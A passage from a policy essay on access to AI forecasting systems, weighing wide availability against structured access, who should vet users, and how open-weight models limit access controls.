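Forethought, which has thought about misuse more than most, concludes that forecasting tools are most likely to do good if they spread widely, though it calls this a best guess and a judgement call. Part of the reason is that people with better forecasts make better decisions. Forethought also expects a benefit that depends on many people having the tools. If a transit agency, its union and the local newspaper can all get a similar analysis of a pay dispute, it becomes much harder for the agency to pretend that it is bankrupt or for the union to bluff about a strike. Good forecasts might also help governments notice dangers, including dangers from AI itself, in time to change course.

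Restricting access too narrowly also carries risks. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that unequal access to the best AI systems favours abuse. Advantages could also compound, because people who reason well are better at finding tools that help them reason. In one of its scenarios, an elite keeps an accurate view of the world while everyone else is left with a distorted one indefinitely. Forethought says it is unclear how likely this is. It could happen without criminals or hostile states. For example, a careful vetting system run by well-meaning people could make it more likely by admitting ministries and banks but turning away unions and small newspapers that can't complete the application forms.

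Wide access can also protect the people a forecast might hurt. In the island example, suppose that the allies would respond with 80 percent probability in a normal week but only 50 percent in the third week of August, when their ships are in port. If only the attacker can find that out, the attacker will choose August. If the islanders have the same system, they can ask for one ship to stay out that week, which keeps the probability of a response at 80 percent all year. A restriction that stopped the attacker would also have worked. But the attacker is more likely than the islanders to have a front company that could get around a restriction, and one that stopped only the islanders would be worse than none.

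Shevlane responds to the charge that structured access centralises power. First, he argues that when everyone has a tool, each person can use it freely but has a say in how others use it only if a government or some other accountable body sets the rules for access. Second, he doubts that free access mostly helps the weak. If modern handcuffs became widely available, police officers would benefit, because they are the ones allowed to make arrests, and an employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss.

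The comparison with handcuffs fits personal prediction well. If anyone could use the agency's model, a stalker, an employer or a secret police force could use it to find people, while an ordinary rider would gain almost nothing from knowing where the mayor gets off the train. The comparison fits event forecasting less well. A union can act on a strike forecast without anyone's permission, and may gain more from it than the agency, which can already afford consultants. Power still matters, because only a government with a navy can do much with a forecast about an island, but the weaker side often needs the warning more.

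The arguments for and against restricting access both depend on how good the systems become. At present, a hostile user gets roughly what a good team of human forecasters would provide, so strict licensing of ordinary event forecasts would prevent little harm and would deny cheap advice to people who could never pay for it before. If the systems became far better than any human team, an attacker would gain much more from access, and so would a ruling party that kept them for itself. Controlling access would then be more important, but letting one company or ministry control it would be more dangerous.

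### Who decides which users are malicious

For now, the companies that provide these systems decide who can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their discretion. Companies know their systems and can act within hours, but they earn money from the customers they are judging. A start-up that depends on hedge-fund subscriptions has little reason to ask what its largest client is doing with the forecasts.

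A government could instead decide who gets access, and sanctions lists already settle some cases. Anthropic reviews applicants for its least restricted tier in collaboration with the US government, which makes sense for companies that test the American power grid. The same arrangement would be more awkward for forecasts about foreign policy, because Washington might classify a foreign ministry's questions as hostile when they were only inconvenient. Governments are also among the most likely customers for the forecasts and among the most likely to abuse them. Shevlane suggests that structured access could keep such tools from governments that want them for political repression, but a government that controlled access would be unlikely to deny it to itself.

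Shevlane also suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide, by common standards, who gets which abilities. Carter and Butchello want something similar for biology, with transparent and consistently applied criteria, and they recommend that funders offer low-cost hosting to developers who follow the rules. This would help developers like Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning Metaculus bot alone and would struggle to vet users as well. The drawback is that a person wrongly refused access would be shut out of everything on the platform, and a single break-in could expose every customer's questions. Such a platform would need an appeals process and would need to keep customers' questions only briefly.

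When the customer is a state, whether a use is malicious is partly a political judgement, and no access arrangement avoids this problem. The British government may see its forecasts of another country's next move as prudent, while that country may see them as preparation for aggression. Companies can reduce the problem by banning particular acts, such as tracking private individuals, manipulating a market or targeting an ethnic group, instead of judging the customer's general character. Those bans won't catch a general who asks about allied navies, and probably no rule could.

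### What open models leave to control

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate structured access as technically ready, meaning that it faces no technological hurdle. That is true of hosting, logins and limits. But Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls stop working once capable models are widely available, because no provider can cut off a user who has a copy. Leaks and independent rebuilding have the same effect as deliberate release.

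The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites TechCrunch reporting that some cybersecurity researchers find the limits on OpenAI's defensive tier a handicap, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In February, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong hacking abilities, some of them open, would soon be available, and it wanted defenders to get a head start.

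Giving defenders early access helps more in cybersecurity than in forecasting. Software flaws usually stay fixed once a company repairs them, so six months of early access provides lasting protection. But an island that uses a forecast to protect itself during a vulnerable week this August will have another vulnerable week next year, and by then the attacker may have its own forecasting system. Public models already forecast respectably after a little training, so a hostile customer that a company refuses today can probably build a somewhat less accurate system with a few weeks of work.

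Refusing a request is effective for longer when the forecast depends on private data. Someone who is refused a strike forecast based on the news can download a model that produces one. To reproduce a forecast based on this fortnight's staff travel records, they would need the records, which they can't get unless the agency has lost them. The same applies to forecasts that use Park and colleagues' interviews or the licensed archives held by some forecasting companies. Strict tiers, individual review and checks on what leaves the system are therefore easiest to justify for forecasts that use such data. Lighter controls seem reasonable for forecasts from public information, such as verifying the identity of heavy users, setting limits that slow down copying, and having someone read the account-level alerts.
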